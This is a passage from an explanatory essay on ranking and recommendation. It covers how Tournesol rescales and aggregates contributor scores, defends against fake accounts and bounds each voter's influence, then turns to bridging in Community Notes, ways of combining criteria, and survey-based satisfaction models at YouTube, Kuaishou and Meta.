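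The software uses a pair of videos to find the multiplier only if both people have compared the two and given them clearly different scores. In the 2023 version, the gap between the scores must be at least twice the sum of their uncertainties. A single comparison is never enough, because even at full strength it produces a gap of 10, and with an uncertainty of 10 for each video, the gap would have to be 40. If a contributor has no such pair in common with anyone in the reference group, the published formulas leave their scores unchanged. Rescaling therefore has the least effect on the scores of occasional contributors, which are also the most uncertain.

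The multiplier depends on the size of the gaps, not their direction. If Anna puts A four points above B and Ben puts A two points below B, the ratio is still 2. This step therefore matches how strongly the two people express themselves without assuming that they agree.

The shift assumes some agreement between judges. If Ben really thought all three videos were worse than Anna did, the software would treat this as a difference in scale and remove it. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right, because a harsh judge and a judge used to better videos can give the same scores.

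Allouah and colleagues' guarantee of correct results also assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences, that any two people have both scored at least one pair of videos and each gave the two videos different scores, and that enough people have scored every video. Tournesol's contributors disagree, and many have no videos in common, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

### From rescaled scores to the numbers on the site

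The rescaled scores still include extreme values and have no natural unit. In the 2023 version, the software produces the numbers visitors see as follows.

It begins by *standardising* the scores. It finds a distance from the middle that covers about 90% of them, and divides every score by that distance. A standard deviation would work poorly here because a few extreme scores could make it very large. Each score counts in inverse proportion to the number of videos its contributor has compared, so contributors who have judged many videos don't dominate this step.

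The software then *shifts the zero* by subtracting roughly the 15th percentile of the standardised scores, which leaves most rated videos above zero. Without this step, an average rated video would score near 0, the same as a video that nobody has rated, even though contributors mostly choose good videos.

After combining the contributors' scores for each video with a robust median that takes account of their voting rights, the software *squashes* the result to between −100 and 100:

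displayed score = 100*x* / √(1 + *x*²)

where *x* is the standardised and shifted score. It also squashes the individual scores separately for display.

For a rough illustration, suppose that standardising divides the scores by 6 and shifting then adds 0.6.

| Rescaled score | Standardised | Shifted | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −1 | −0.4 | −37 |
| −3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 51 |
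| 3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 74 |
| 30 | 5 | 5.6 | 98.4 |
| 60 | 10 | 10.6 | 99.6 |

In this example, an average rated video gets a displayed score of about 51. Hoang and colleagues chose the 15% figure partly because it put most individual scores around 50, which left room above that to distinguish the best videos.

Squashing keeps the order of the videos but greatly reduces the differences between extreme scores. The last two rows are 30 points apart before these steps and 1.2 points apart afterwards. One displayed point therefore represents a much larger difference near the top of the scale than in the middle, and going from 98 to 99 takes over 100 times as large an increase in *x* as going from 50 to 51. It is probably best to undo the squashing before averaging the displayed scores or calculating correlations from them, using *x* = *s*/√(1 − *s*²), where *s* is the displayed score divided by 100.

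## Deciding whose judgments count

Tournesol lets anyone open an account, and one person with a script can open hundreds. If every account counted equally, that person could decide which videos the site recommends. Gaining influence through many fake accounts is called a *Sybil attack*, and it can be easy enough to attempt on a huge scale. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years.

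One defence against fake accounts is to require money or computing power for each account, but this favours rich contributors and doesn't stop rich attackers. Another is to check that each account belongs to a different person, which is hard with many users. Hoang and colleagues chose an easier method that relies on email addresses and people vouching for each other.

### How Tournesol assigns trust

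Tournesol's managers keep a public list of trusted email domains, where one person can't easily get many addresses. The World Health Organization's domain qualifies, but Gmail doesn't. A contributor with a verified address at a trusted domain starts with a trust score of 0.8, and everyone else starts at 0. The 2024 description of the system gives the higher score as 1, but its simulations use 0.8, as do the examples below.

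Most people have no address at such a domain, so contributors can also vouch for one another. In the original 2021 rules, a vouch meant that the other account belonged to a human who used no other account on the site. A vouch does not indicate whether that person has good judgment.

An algorithm called LipschiTrust then passes trust along the vouches. It adapts an older method, EigenTrust, which works much like Google's PageRank but doesn't limit how much influence one account can have. For each contributor,

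trust = starting trust + 0.8 × sum over vouchers of [voucher's trust / (5 + number of people the voucher has vouched for)]

and the algorithm cuts any result above 1 down to 1. The factor 0.8 is the *decay*. The 5 acts as if each voucher had also vouched for five imaginary people. Without it, a second vouch would halve the value of the first, and contributors would have a reason not to vouch for newcomers.

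Suppose Clara has a trust score of 0.8 and vouches for people who have no other source of trust.

| People Clara vouches for | Trust each receives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.64 |

A newcomer would need vouches from eight people like Clara, each vouching for nobody else, to reach a score of 0.8.

Clara could also vouch for fake accounts that vouch for further fake accounts. But at most 80% of the trust passes on at each step, so one unit of trust can create at most

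0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4

further units. Hoang and colleagues proved that removing one contributor's vouches changes everyone's trust by at most four times that contributor's own trust, calculated without those vouches. Since trust can't exceed 1, one contributor's vouches move at most 4 units in total, however many fake accounts they create. For Clara the limit is 3.2. With her own 0.8, she could control as much trust as five honest people at trusted domains.

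A smaller decay would tighten this limit. At 0.5, one contributor's vouches could move only 1 unit, but a newcomer with one vouch from Clara would get 0.067 instead of 0.107. The limit also assumes that the list of domains is sound. An administrator who could create addresses at a trusted university would gain another 0.8 from each address without needing any vouches.

### From trust to voting rights

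Tournesol's users wanted untrusted contributors to count too. The software therefore gives them some voting rights on each video, but caps the total. It first adds up the trust of everyone who judged the video. It then allows voting rights to exceed trust by a total of

tolerated excess = 2 + 0.1 × total trust

Finally, it looks for a minimum voting right that uses up this excess and raises everyone below the minimum to that level. The minimum can't be higher than 1.

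Suppose 20 contributors with trust 0.8 each and 500 untrusted accounts publicly judge one video. The total trust is 16, so the tolerated excess is 2 + 0.1 × 16 = 3.6. Each untrusted account gets a weight of 3.6/500 = 0.0072, and together they hold 3.6/19.6, or about 18%, of the total weight.

| Untrusted accounts | Voting right of each | Their share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 18% |
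| 50 | 0.072 | 18% |
| 500 | 0.0072 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 0.00072 | 18% |

Five genuine newcomers each have nearly as much influence as a trusted contributor, and an attacker gains no total influence by going from 500 accounts to 5,000. But fake accounts can still reduce the influence of real people. If 50 of the 500 accounts belong to honest newcomers, adding the other 450 cuts the newcomers' combined voting right from 3.6 to 0.36.

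Contributors can also hide their judgments of a video from the public, but doing so halves their voting right on it. Hoang and colleagues treat private judgments as a weakness because outsiders can't audit them. The halving most disadvantages people with a good reason to hide their judgments, such as someone recommending a video that criticises their government or employer.

### Why a robust median limits each voter

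Voting rights offer little protection if the software then averages the judgments. If nine people give a video 0 and a tenth wants the average to be 5, the tenth can report 50. An ordinary median prevents this when many people have judged the video, but most videos on a large platform have few judges or none. An attacker who is the only judge can set the median to anything.

Allouah and colleagues solve this with a *quadratically regularised median*. It is the value *m* that minimises

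*m*²/(2*L*) + sum over contributors of (voting right × |*m* − contributor's score|)

The first term pulls the result towards zero, and the pull gets stronger as *m* moves away from zero. Each contributor pulls towards their own score with a force equal to their voting right, however extreme the score is. One contributor with a voting right of 1 can therefore move the result by at most *L*, and *F* malicious ones by at most *F* × *L*. Tournesol sets *L* to 0.1. In the table, everyone is assumed to have a voting right of 1 and the scores to have no uncertainty.

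| Who judged the video | Mean | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker reporting 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 5 honest people reporting 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same 5 and the attacker | 17.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 30 honest people reporting 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same 30 and the attacker | 4.2 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows a drawback of this protection, since five people agree completely but the video gets only half the score they gave it. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a larger *L* gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, while a smaller *L* made the scores more resistant to untrustworthy users.

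The limit also stops crowds of fake accounts from getting a video onto Tournesol's recommendation list by themselves. If no trusted contributor has judged a video, the tolerated excess is 2, so untrusted accounts can raise its score to at most 0.2, however many there are. The site would display this as 19.6, just below the minimum of 20 for recommended videos. A trusted insider is harder to stop. Someone like Clara, with 4 units of trust under her control and a tolerated excess of 2.4, could have up to 6.4 units of voting rights, and the limits would then allow a displayed score as high as 54.

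These limits apply to single steps of the calculation. Allouah and colleagues proved a limit for their complete method, including rescaling, but Tournesol uses a modified version of that method. Hoang and colleagues say they have no security guarantee for the whole system.

### What is proved about honest answers

Limiting a voter's influence doesn't give them a reason to be honest. A voting rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) credits Moulin with proving in 1980 that the median of single numbers is strategyproof. Suppose you think a video deserves a 1 and the median is 3. Reporting −10 instead of 1 changes nothing, because both are below the median. Reporting more than 3 could only move the median further from 1.

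Small details of a voting rule can give voters a reason to misreport. If two voters prefer 0 and 1 and the rule takes the midpoint of their reports, honest reports give 0.5, but the first voter can get 0 by reporting −1.

The regularised median is also strategyproof for a single video if voters report exact scores and want the result to be as close as possible to their own. The other votes limit how far one voter can move the result, and an honest report brings it as close to that voter's true score as those limits allow. But Tournesol also accounts for uncertainty, which weakens a contributor's pull on the result when their score is close to it. When the distance between the two equals the uncertainty, the pull is 71% of its maximum. A contributor can increase it by exaggerating, so the method is no longer strategyproof.

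Real contributors also have more choices than the theorem allows. They decide which videos to judge, and they report comparisons instead of scores. They may care only that their favourite ranks above a rival, not about its exact score. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether their full method is strategyproof.

If a project treated each person's scores on several criteria as one point in space, the natural extension of the median would be the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's reported points. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that in two or more dimensions, this method puts no limit on how much a voter might gain by lying. The worst cases need very specific arrangements of votes, and with many independent voters the possible gain is usually bounded. But the best lie tends to exaggerate whatever already divides people most, so a population of strategic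 voters could end up ignoring everything else. Tournesol avoids this problem by scoring each criterion separately.

### When strategic users help others

People who misreport aren't always trying to cheat. On TikTok, users have organised to like and comment on posts by creators they believe the algorithm suppresses, whether or not the posts interest them. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to change what other people saw.

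Their model has a majority of users who like popular items and a minority who like niche ones. The system learns only the strongest patterns in the data, so it may recommend popular items to everyone. If enough majority users boost a niche item, the system starts to identify the users who really want it. The boost has to be strong enough for the system to learn from but weaker than the participants' interest in their own favourites, or the system will start recommending the niche item to them too. Under these conditions, some minority users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones.

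The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They trained a language model to pick two books out of four for each reader, and chose ten authors whose books it rarely recommended correctly. They then altered the training data as if 80% of the readers of popular books had added one of those authors' books to their shelves. Before the campaign, the model recommended the authors to interested readers between 7% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random picks. Afterwards it did so at least 90% of the time, and its overall accuracy barely fell. However, each author had only 10 to 26 interested readers, and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of their target group.

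This study concerns likes and similar interactions, but the problem it raises also applies to quality judgments. A campaign for a neglected author and a campaign for a bad product can produce the same data. Limiting each person's influence weakens both campaigns, and the software has no way to identify which one deserved to succeed.

### Equal votes

The best argument for giving everyone an equal vote is that nobody then has to decide whose opinion is better. Equal voting is also easy to explain and check. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the median's version of this principle as "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

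The main objection is that treating participants equally doesn't give everyone affected an equal say. Tournesol doesn't treat even its participants equally, because its trusted email domains favour people in institutions. In the example with 500 untrusted accounts, a university employee's vote counts 111 times as much as the vote of a plumber with a Gmail address. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that relying on email domains alone would be "very exclusive". Vouching helps people who know someone at a trusted institution, but the plumber may not know anyone there.

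A project could reduce this bias by accepting more kinds of evidence that someone is a real person, such as a meeting at a public library. Tournesol could also publish how its rankings would change if it gave every vouched contributor the same weight as contributors with trusted addresses. If the rankings barely changed, the bias would matter less.

### More weight for experts

Some criteria require knowledge to judge. Suppose each person judges independently whether a medical video is reliable, and the majority decides. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time. But if the video is misleading enough that each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time for 11 people and 2% for 101. In that case, adding voters makes the result worse, and one expert who is right 90% of the time would do far better.

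It is difficult to decide who the experts are. A virologist has no special authority on tax policy, or on which of two videos is more relaxing. Whoever certifies experts gains power over the results, and attackers would have a reason to acquire the right credentials. Trusted domains are a poor substitute, since an accountant at the World Health Organization gets the same starting trust as an epidemiologist there.

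Hoang and colleagues leave expert weighting to future work. They suggest certifying expertise by topic and criterion, perhaps with help from bodies such as the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. The case for expert weighting is strongest for "reliable and not misleading", which concerns facts, and much weaker for deciding what should be recommended, which also depends on what people value.

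### Correcting for underrepresented groups

A project can also give more weight to votes from groups that rarely take part, as platforms can with survey answers. Hoang and colleagues suggest using the votes of similar contributors to predict how absent people would have voted.

Reweighting votes to match the population gives people a reason to lie about who they are. Suppose a group makes up 40% of the population but only 5% of contributors. Reweighting multiplies each member's vote by 0.40/0.05 = 8 and everyone else's by 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63. An attacker could make a fake account almost 13 times as influential by claiming to belong to the group. Checking such claims would mean collecting sensitive information about the people the correction is meant to help.

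A platform that surveys its own users has an advantage because it may already know their age or country. An open project could instead recruit from the missing groups, or let inactive people delegate their votes to someone they trust. Hoang and colleagues list delegation as another idea to develop.

### Agreement across opposed groups

*Bridging* gives weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of X's algorithm, which predicts each rating as

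rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates the last three terms from the ratings, so nobody has to label users as left or right. X normally shows a note only if its estimated helpfulness is above 0.40.

Suppose the overall average is 0.3, raters are equally lenient, and two opposed camps have viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5. All 90 raters from the first camp call note P helpful, and all 10 from the second call it unhelpful. Note Q gets an average rating of 0.75 from both camps. A simple vote favours P, by 90% to 75%. But a helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 1 explain P's ratings exactly, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. For Q, the helpfulness is 0.45 and the viewpoint is 0. X would show Q and not P. (The real algorithm also penalises large values, which changes the numbers somewhat.)

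The strongest arguments for bridging are that a large faction can't win by numbers alone and that people may more readily accept a verdict their own side supports. Selvam and colleagues cite studies in which Community Notes reduced the spread of misleading posts and increased trust in fact-checking. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at X's parent company. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper about the system's dependence on professional fact-checkers, refers to emerging evidence that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least in some subjects.

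The main objection is that bridging leaves out too much. Only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes in X's January 2025 data had "helpful" status, while 88.1% still needed more ratings. Published notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, according to figures collected by Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. By then, most of a post's eventual viewers have usually seen it, which may be why studies disagree about the effect on early spread. Truong and colleagues also cite a finding that X never showed the accurate note on 74% of misleading posts that had one.

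They then tested X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. When 2,000 raters judged every one of 2,000 notes, it wrongly held back only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With 20,000 notes and realistic gaps in the ratings, it held back more than 40% of the helpful notes in every condition they tried. The tests also differed in other settings, but the contrast suggests that the algorithm works much better with plenty of data. It also broke down completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, even without coordinating.

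Coordinated groups can also fake agreement between camps. Selvam and colleagues estimated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, so the formula lacks the monotonicity that Tournesol's model has for individual scores. Their analysis covers only the core formula, and X has other safeguards and has added more in response to this work.

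Tournesol has adopted a simpler preference for agreement. In 2024 Hoang and colleagues replaced the median with a 20% quantile, so voters holding about 80% of the weight think a video deserves at least the score it gets. Suppose many people judge two videos. Everyone gives the first a 1, while 70% give the second a 3 and 30% give it a −2. The median ranks the second video higher (3 against 1), but the 20% quantile ranks it lower (−2 against 1). Unlike bridging, this method doesn't identify opposed camps, so the majority can still overrule a group with less than 20% of the weight.

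A low quantile also helps anyone who wants a video to fail, since they need only a little over a fifth of the weight. In the earlier example, the 500 untrusted accounts have 18%, just short of this. If only ten trusted contributors had judged the video, those accounts would have 26%. Because of the limit on each voter's pull, the accounts could still lower the score by at most 0.28, but that could be enough to take a video off the recommendation list.

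Hoang and colleagues tested different quantiles on 484 videos that at least ten contributors had judged. The videos that fell furthest in rank were political or about divisive subjects such as eating meat. Yet in 2020, Hoang's example of an important message was a video arguing for eating less meat. A rule that rewards agreement can therefore push down the rankings the videos that one of Tournesol's criteria is meant to promote.

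Disagreement among raters matters more for recommendations than for fact-checks. X shows a post without a note if raters can't agree on the note, but a recommendation list replaces a disputed video with something else, so a list built on agreement will tend to fill up with uncontroversial videos. A project could limit this by using bridging, which requires agreement between opponents, for reliability and an ordinary median for importance. Agreement between opponents is some evidence that a video is accurate.

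## Combining criteria and ranking content that nobody has judged

Scores on separate criteria have to be combined to rank videos, because one video may be more reliable and another more engaging. The usual method is a weighted sum. Platforms combine predictions the same way, but here users may be able to change the weights.

Suppose video A scores −40 on "reliable and not misleading" and 90 on "engaging and thought-provoking", while video B scores 30 on both. With equal weights, B ranks first, by 60 to 50. If a user who wants livelier videos doubles the weight on "engaging", A ranks first, by 140 to 90.

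The user probably wanted livelier videos among the reliable ones, but a weighted sum can't express that because it lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Here the misleading video, A, moves into first place once the weight on "engaging" passes about 1.17, which takes only a small adjustment.

### Limiting what a high score can buy

A *minimum threshold* removes every video that scores below a set level on a criterion, whatever its other scores. *Diminishing returns* make each extra point count for less as a score rises. One version replaces each score *s* with −exp(−*s*/50) before adding the scores together. Improving from −40 to −30 is then worth about 11 times as much as improving from 80 to 90.

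| Rule | Equal weights | Double weight on "engaging" | When A ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A 50, B 60 | A 140, B 90 | Weight above 1.17 |
| Minimum reliability of 0 | A removed, B 60 | A removed, B 90 | Never |
| Diminishing returns | A −2.39, B −1.10 | A −2.56, B −1.65 | Weight above 4.4 |

The threshold is the easiest rule to explain, and no choice of weights can override it. But a threshold of 0 excludes a video that scores −1 and admits one that scores 1, even though the uncertainty in both scores may be far larger than two points. Whoever sets the threshold must also decide how to treat videos whose reliability nobody has judged. Tournesol's method pulls scores towards zero when there is little evidence, so a minimum of 0 would admit unjudged videos and a minimum of 20 would exclude them.

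Diminishing returns avoid a sharp cut-off, but somebody has to choose the curve. If the formula divides by 100 instead of 50, A needs a weight of only 2.2 to win. One reasonable compromise would be to remove only videos that are clearly below the minimum after allowing for uncertainty, and apply diminishing returns to the rest.

Tournesol's displayed scores already have diminishing returns at the top, because the last step of the calculation squashes them to between −100 and 100. Without this step, A's scores would be −0.44 and 2.06 and B's would both be 0.31, so A would win even with equal weights. But the squashing also compresses very low scores. A dangerously misleading video can't score below −100 for reliability, and high scores on other criteria can still offset that in a weighted sum of displayed scores.

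Multiplying is another way to stop one high value from hiding a low one. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranking system that combined its predictions by "weighted multiplication", which normally means raising each prediction to a power before multiplying. Suppose one video has a 0.9 probability of a click and a 0.05 probability of a good rating, and another has 0.4 for both. Adding ranks the first video higher (0.95 to 0.80), while multiplying ranks the second higher (0.16 to 0.045). Multiplying works for probabilities but not for scores that can be negative.

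### Minimums for the whole feed

Large platforms also set minimums for averages across all recommendations. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, explain how YouTube keeps secondary measures above a required level while it maximises a main one, such as predicted long-term satisfaction. The system works in four steps:

1. For a small share of requests, it picks two candidates at random, shows them in prominent positions and records how people respond.
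2. For each possible set of weights, it checks which video in each pair the ranking formula would put first, and averages the secondary measure over those winners.
3. Among the weights that meet every minimum, it chooses the smallest, so that the original ranking changes as little as possible.
4. It repeats the process regularly, for example every day, because both the videos and the models change.

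To test this, the researchers used a version of the model that they knew would reduce one property of the recommended videos. That property fell by 13.4% with a fixed weight and by 2.25% with automatic weights. The automatic weights therefore prevented most of the loss, but the remaining drop was still larger than the 0.8% that routine retraining typically causes.

An average can also hide bad individual recommendations. If nine videos score 30 for reliability and one scores −40, the average is 23, so the list passes a minimum average of 20 despite containing a misleading video. To keep such videos out, a platform also needs a minimum score for each video.

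### Ranking a feed by the user's own values

User-set weights are useful only if people can see what the weights do. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) tested this in 2025 with X users in the United States. They used the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6. The ranking algorithm multiplied each rating by the user's weight for that value, between −1 and 1, and added the results.

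The language model's ratings differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average. Individual annotators differed from the consensus of the other annotators by 1.07 points, so the model did slightly better than a single person. However, an error of nearly a point is large on this scale.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds, each with 20 posts drawn from about 270 in their own "For You" timeline. One feed kept X's order and the other ranked the posts by a single value that the person rated highly. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised a feed ranked by "caring" 89.7% of the time, but one ranked by avoiding upset to others only 47.1% of the time.

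In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% of the time if they had moved more than one. If we assume that people who didn't recognise their feed guessed, and were right half the time, they really recognised it in about 45% of trials with one slider and 23% with several. Moving still more sliders did not reduce recognition significantly further, but it was already low enough that it had little room to fall.

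These results show that changing a single weight has a visible effect, but that the combined effect of changing several is hard to follow. They don't show that people prefer the new feeds, because participants were asked to identify a feed rather than choose one to use. The order did change a lot for the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, since their new order had almost no correlation with X's (0.06).

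The weighted sum also increased the number of value-laden posts of every kind in the re-ranked feeds, because a post collects points for each favoured value it expresses and a joke that expresses none scores zero. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues add that linear weights can't express a preference that depends on a combination, such as wanting posts about caring only when the subject is politics.

### Predicting answers that nobody has given

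All these methods need a value for every candidate. A language model can label any post, but human judgments cover very few items. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views and fewer than 2% of those questionnaires get a click, which works out to less than one answer per 10,000 views.

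Platforms train a model on the survey answers they have and use it to predict the missing ones. Each training example pairs a survey answer with what the platform knows about the viewer, the video and how the viewer interacted with it. The model learns which patterns in this information go with good answers. Predicting a survey answer works the same way as predicting a click, but there are far fewer examples to learn from.

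YouTube's 2019 system was an early publicly described ranker that predicted both engagement and satisfaction. For each of a few hundred candidate videos, it predicted engagement signals, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction signals, such as likes, dismissals and ratings. One network made all the predictions. It contained several smaller networks, called experts, and each prediction could draw on a different mix of them, so that learning about clicks interfered less with learning about satisfaction. Engineers hand-tuned the weights that combined the predictions into a final score.

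In live tests, Kumthekar and colleagues compared this design and a conventional network of the same size against a smaller network. The new design improved survey satisfaction by 3.07% and engagement by 0.45%, while the conventional one improved them by 1.89% and 0.10%. Both learned from the same kinds of feedback, so the comparison shows the benefit of better predictions but not how much YouTube gained from using satisfaction data.

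The same paper deals with a bias in behavioural data. People click more on videos near the top of a list partly because of their position, so a model trained on clicks tends to rank highly whatever the previous model recommended. YouTube trained a small separate component to estimate the effect of position and left that component out when ranking new videos. This increased engagement by 0.24%.

Survey answers are so rare that a model trained on everything at once may hardly learn from them. In Li and colleagues' system, they have their own part of the network:

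- A small add-on adjusts the main network's internal description of the user and the video. Only questionnaire answers can change the add-on, so clicks can't overwrite what it has learned.
- A separate group of experts learns to order videos by their questionnaire answers, without changing the main network.
- An extra training term pushes the main ranking to put a video that got a "satisfied" answer further ahead of one that got a "dissatisfied" answer. It uses the gap predicted by the questionnaire experts as its starting point.

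Removing the add-on hurt performance more than removing either of the other two parts. The add-on is small because it replaces a large table with the product of two thin ones. For example, two tables of 1,000 by 8 can replace one of 1,000 by 1,000, which reduces a million numbers to 16,000.

Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached its halfway point. People who swipe away at once are never asked, so the answers provide little information about the videos people reject fastest. *USM* (2024), a paper about using in-feed surveys to limit bad experiences, gives a related reason to collect such answers. Negative feedback is scarce, so recommendation algorithms tend to give more weight to positive signals.

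### How accurate the predictions are

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) shows that a widely repeated claim about the accuracy of recommendations on Facebook Reels, Facebook's short-video section, mixes two different measures. Social Media Today reported that surveys had raised the recommendations' alignment with users' true interests from 48.3% to more than 70%.

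Meta asked randomly chosen viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" It reduced the five possible answers to two, match or no match, and trained a small model to predict them. It then compared the model with its earlier rules for guessing people's interests.

| Measure | Meaning | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
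| Recall | Share of real matches that the system found | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The 48.3% figure is precision, while "more than 70%" fits only accuracy, so the two are not directly comparable. Precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures measure how well a system predicts survey answers, not the share of recommended videos that match people's interests.

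If all six figures come from the same set of answers, the share of matches must have been about 39%, because no other share fits them. For every 1,000 answers, the results would then be roughly as follows.

| Prediction and answer | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a match, user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted a match, user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Missed a real match | 215 | 133 |
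| Correctly predicted no match | 416 | 456 |

A system that always predicted "no match" would be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. The survey model is clearly better than that, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform said in 2024 that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's survey answers, although some models did better. The table above corresponds to a correlation of 0.14 for Meta's earlier rules and 0.41 for its survey model. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differ and Meta simplified the answers, but they suggest that correlations higher than 0.2 are possible.

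A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions explain 4% of the variation in answers. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, then for two random videos, a viewer will favour the one with the higher prediction about 56% of the time. But a ranker chooses from hundreds of candidates. The 1% of videos with the highest predictions would get answers about half a standard deviation above average, which is a useful gain from a weak predictor. Relying heavily on such a predictor also gives its errors more influence.

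Some of the apparent error is randomness in the answers. If the answers have a reliability of 0.5, correcting for this randomness raises the correlation from 0.2 to about 0.28.

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model was also more accurate on some kinds of content than on others, with cats and politics as examples, and that they might need extra surveys where it did badly. A platform should report accuracy for political posts separately, because those are the posts where Milli and colleagues found engagement ranking furthest from what people said they wanted.

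### Choosing which answer to predict

Accurate predictions help only if what they predict is a good sign of value. Meta says publicly that Facebook's feed uses more than 100 prediction models. Meta sorts the main ones into three groups by how well they indicate value. Predictions of clicks, shares and viewing time are in the top group, and the prediction that someone will find a post "worth your time" is in the middle one.

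*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, proposes instead asking people how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and asked other viewers whether a video was worth their time or matched their interests. They then tested whether each answer helped to predict if the person would return to watch videos the next day.

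| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "matches your interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the new question made a significant difference. This is not very surprising, because it asks people almost exactly what the model is meant to predict. It is also narrower than asking whether a video deserves recommending, since someone who keeps coming back for videos they would rather stop watching could honestly answer "very likely".

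The test used people's real answers, but a ranking system has only predicted answers for nearly every viewer. Those predictions come from data the platform already has, so they can't add as much new information as real answers. The five-point improvement is therefore weak evidence of how much the ranking will improve.

Bakhshi and colleagues were cautious about adding the predictions to the ranking. If *p* is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the system adjusts a video's score as follows:

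- if *p* is above 0.76, it adds a fixed bonus
- if *p* is below 0.38, it subtracts a penalty proportional to 0.38 − *p*
- otherwise, it leaves the score alone

The researchers chose the upper limit so that about 80% of the videos above it would get positive answers, and the lower limit so that about 60% of the videos below it would get negative answers. A weighted sum would let small differences between uncertain predictions, such as 0.55 and 0.60, change the order, but this method ignores them. The disadvantage is that a video at 0.77 gets the full bonus and one at 0.75 gets nothing.

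### Results on live platforms

Three recent systems have published results from experiments with real users.

| System | Test | Users' judgments | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels, interest survey | More than 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Kuaishou, satisfaction survey | 7 days, two parts of the service | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |
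| Retentive Relevance | 14 days | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.36% | Sessions per user +0.03% |

All three suggest that a platform can improve users' judgments of its content without losing engagement, at least for a week or two. But companies have more reason to publish successes than failures, and checking for better answers to the same survey that trained the model is the least demanding way to test it. The fall in reported content is stronger evidence because people made those reports without being surveyed, although the model used earlier negative feedback as an input.

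The effects on use differ greatly. Meta's 5.2% gain in "total engagement", which it doesn't define, is about ten times Kuaishou's gain in watch time. The increase in sessions in the third test is only just distinguishable from zero, as its margin of error is 0.026 percentage points.

These gains don't show that models could extend Tournesol's scores to the rest of YouTube. A model for Tournesol would have an easier task in one respect, because it would predict a single global score per video instead of a separate answer for every viewer. But contributors mostly judge good videos, so the model would be trained on few bad ones and might score bad videos much too high. Tournesol could reduce this problem by asking contributors to compare some randomly chosen YouTube videos, and could test the model on a few hundred of these judgments left out of its training data.

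### Instructions in plain words

Users can also tell a platform what they want without waiting for a survey. In October 2026, Meta introduced Facebook controls that let people add and manage topics and say in their own words what they want to see more or less of. A language model interprets the request, and recommendations can change within the same session. Users can express conditions in words that they can't set with sliders, such as local news without crime stories.

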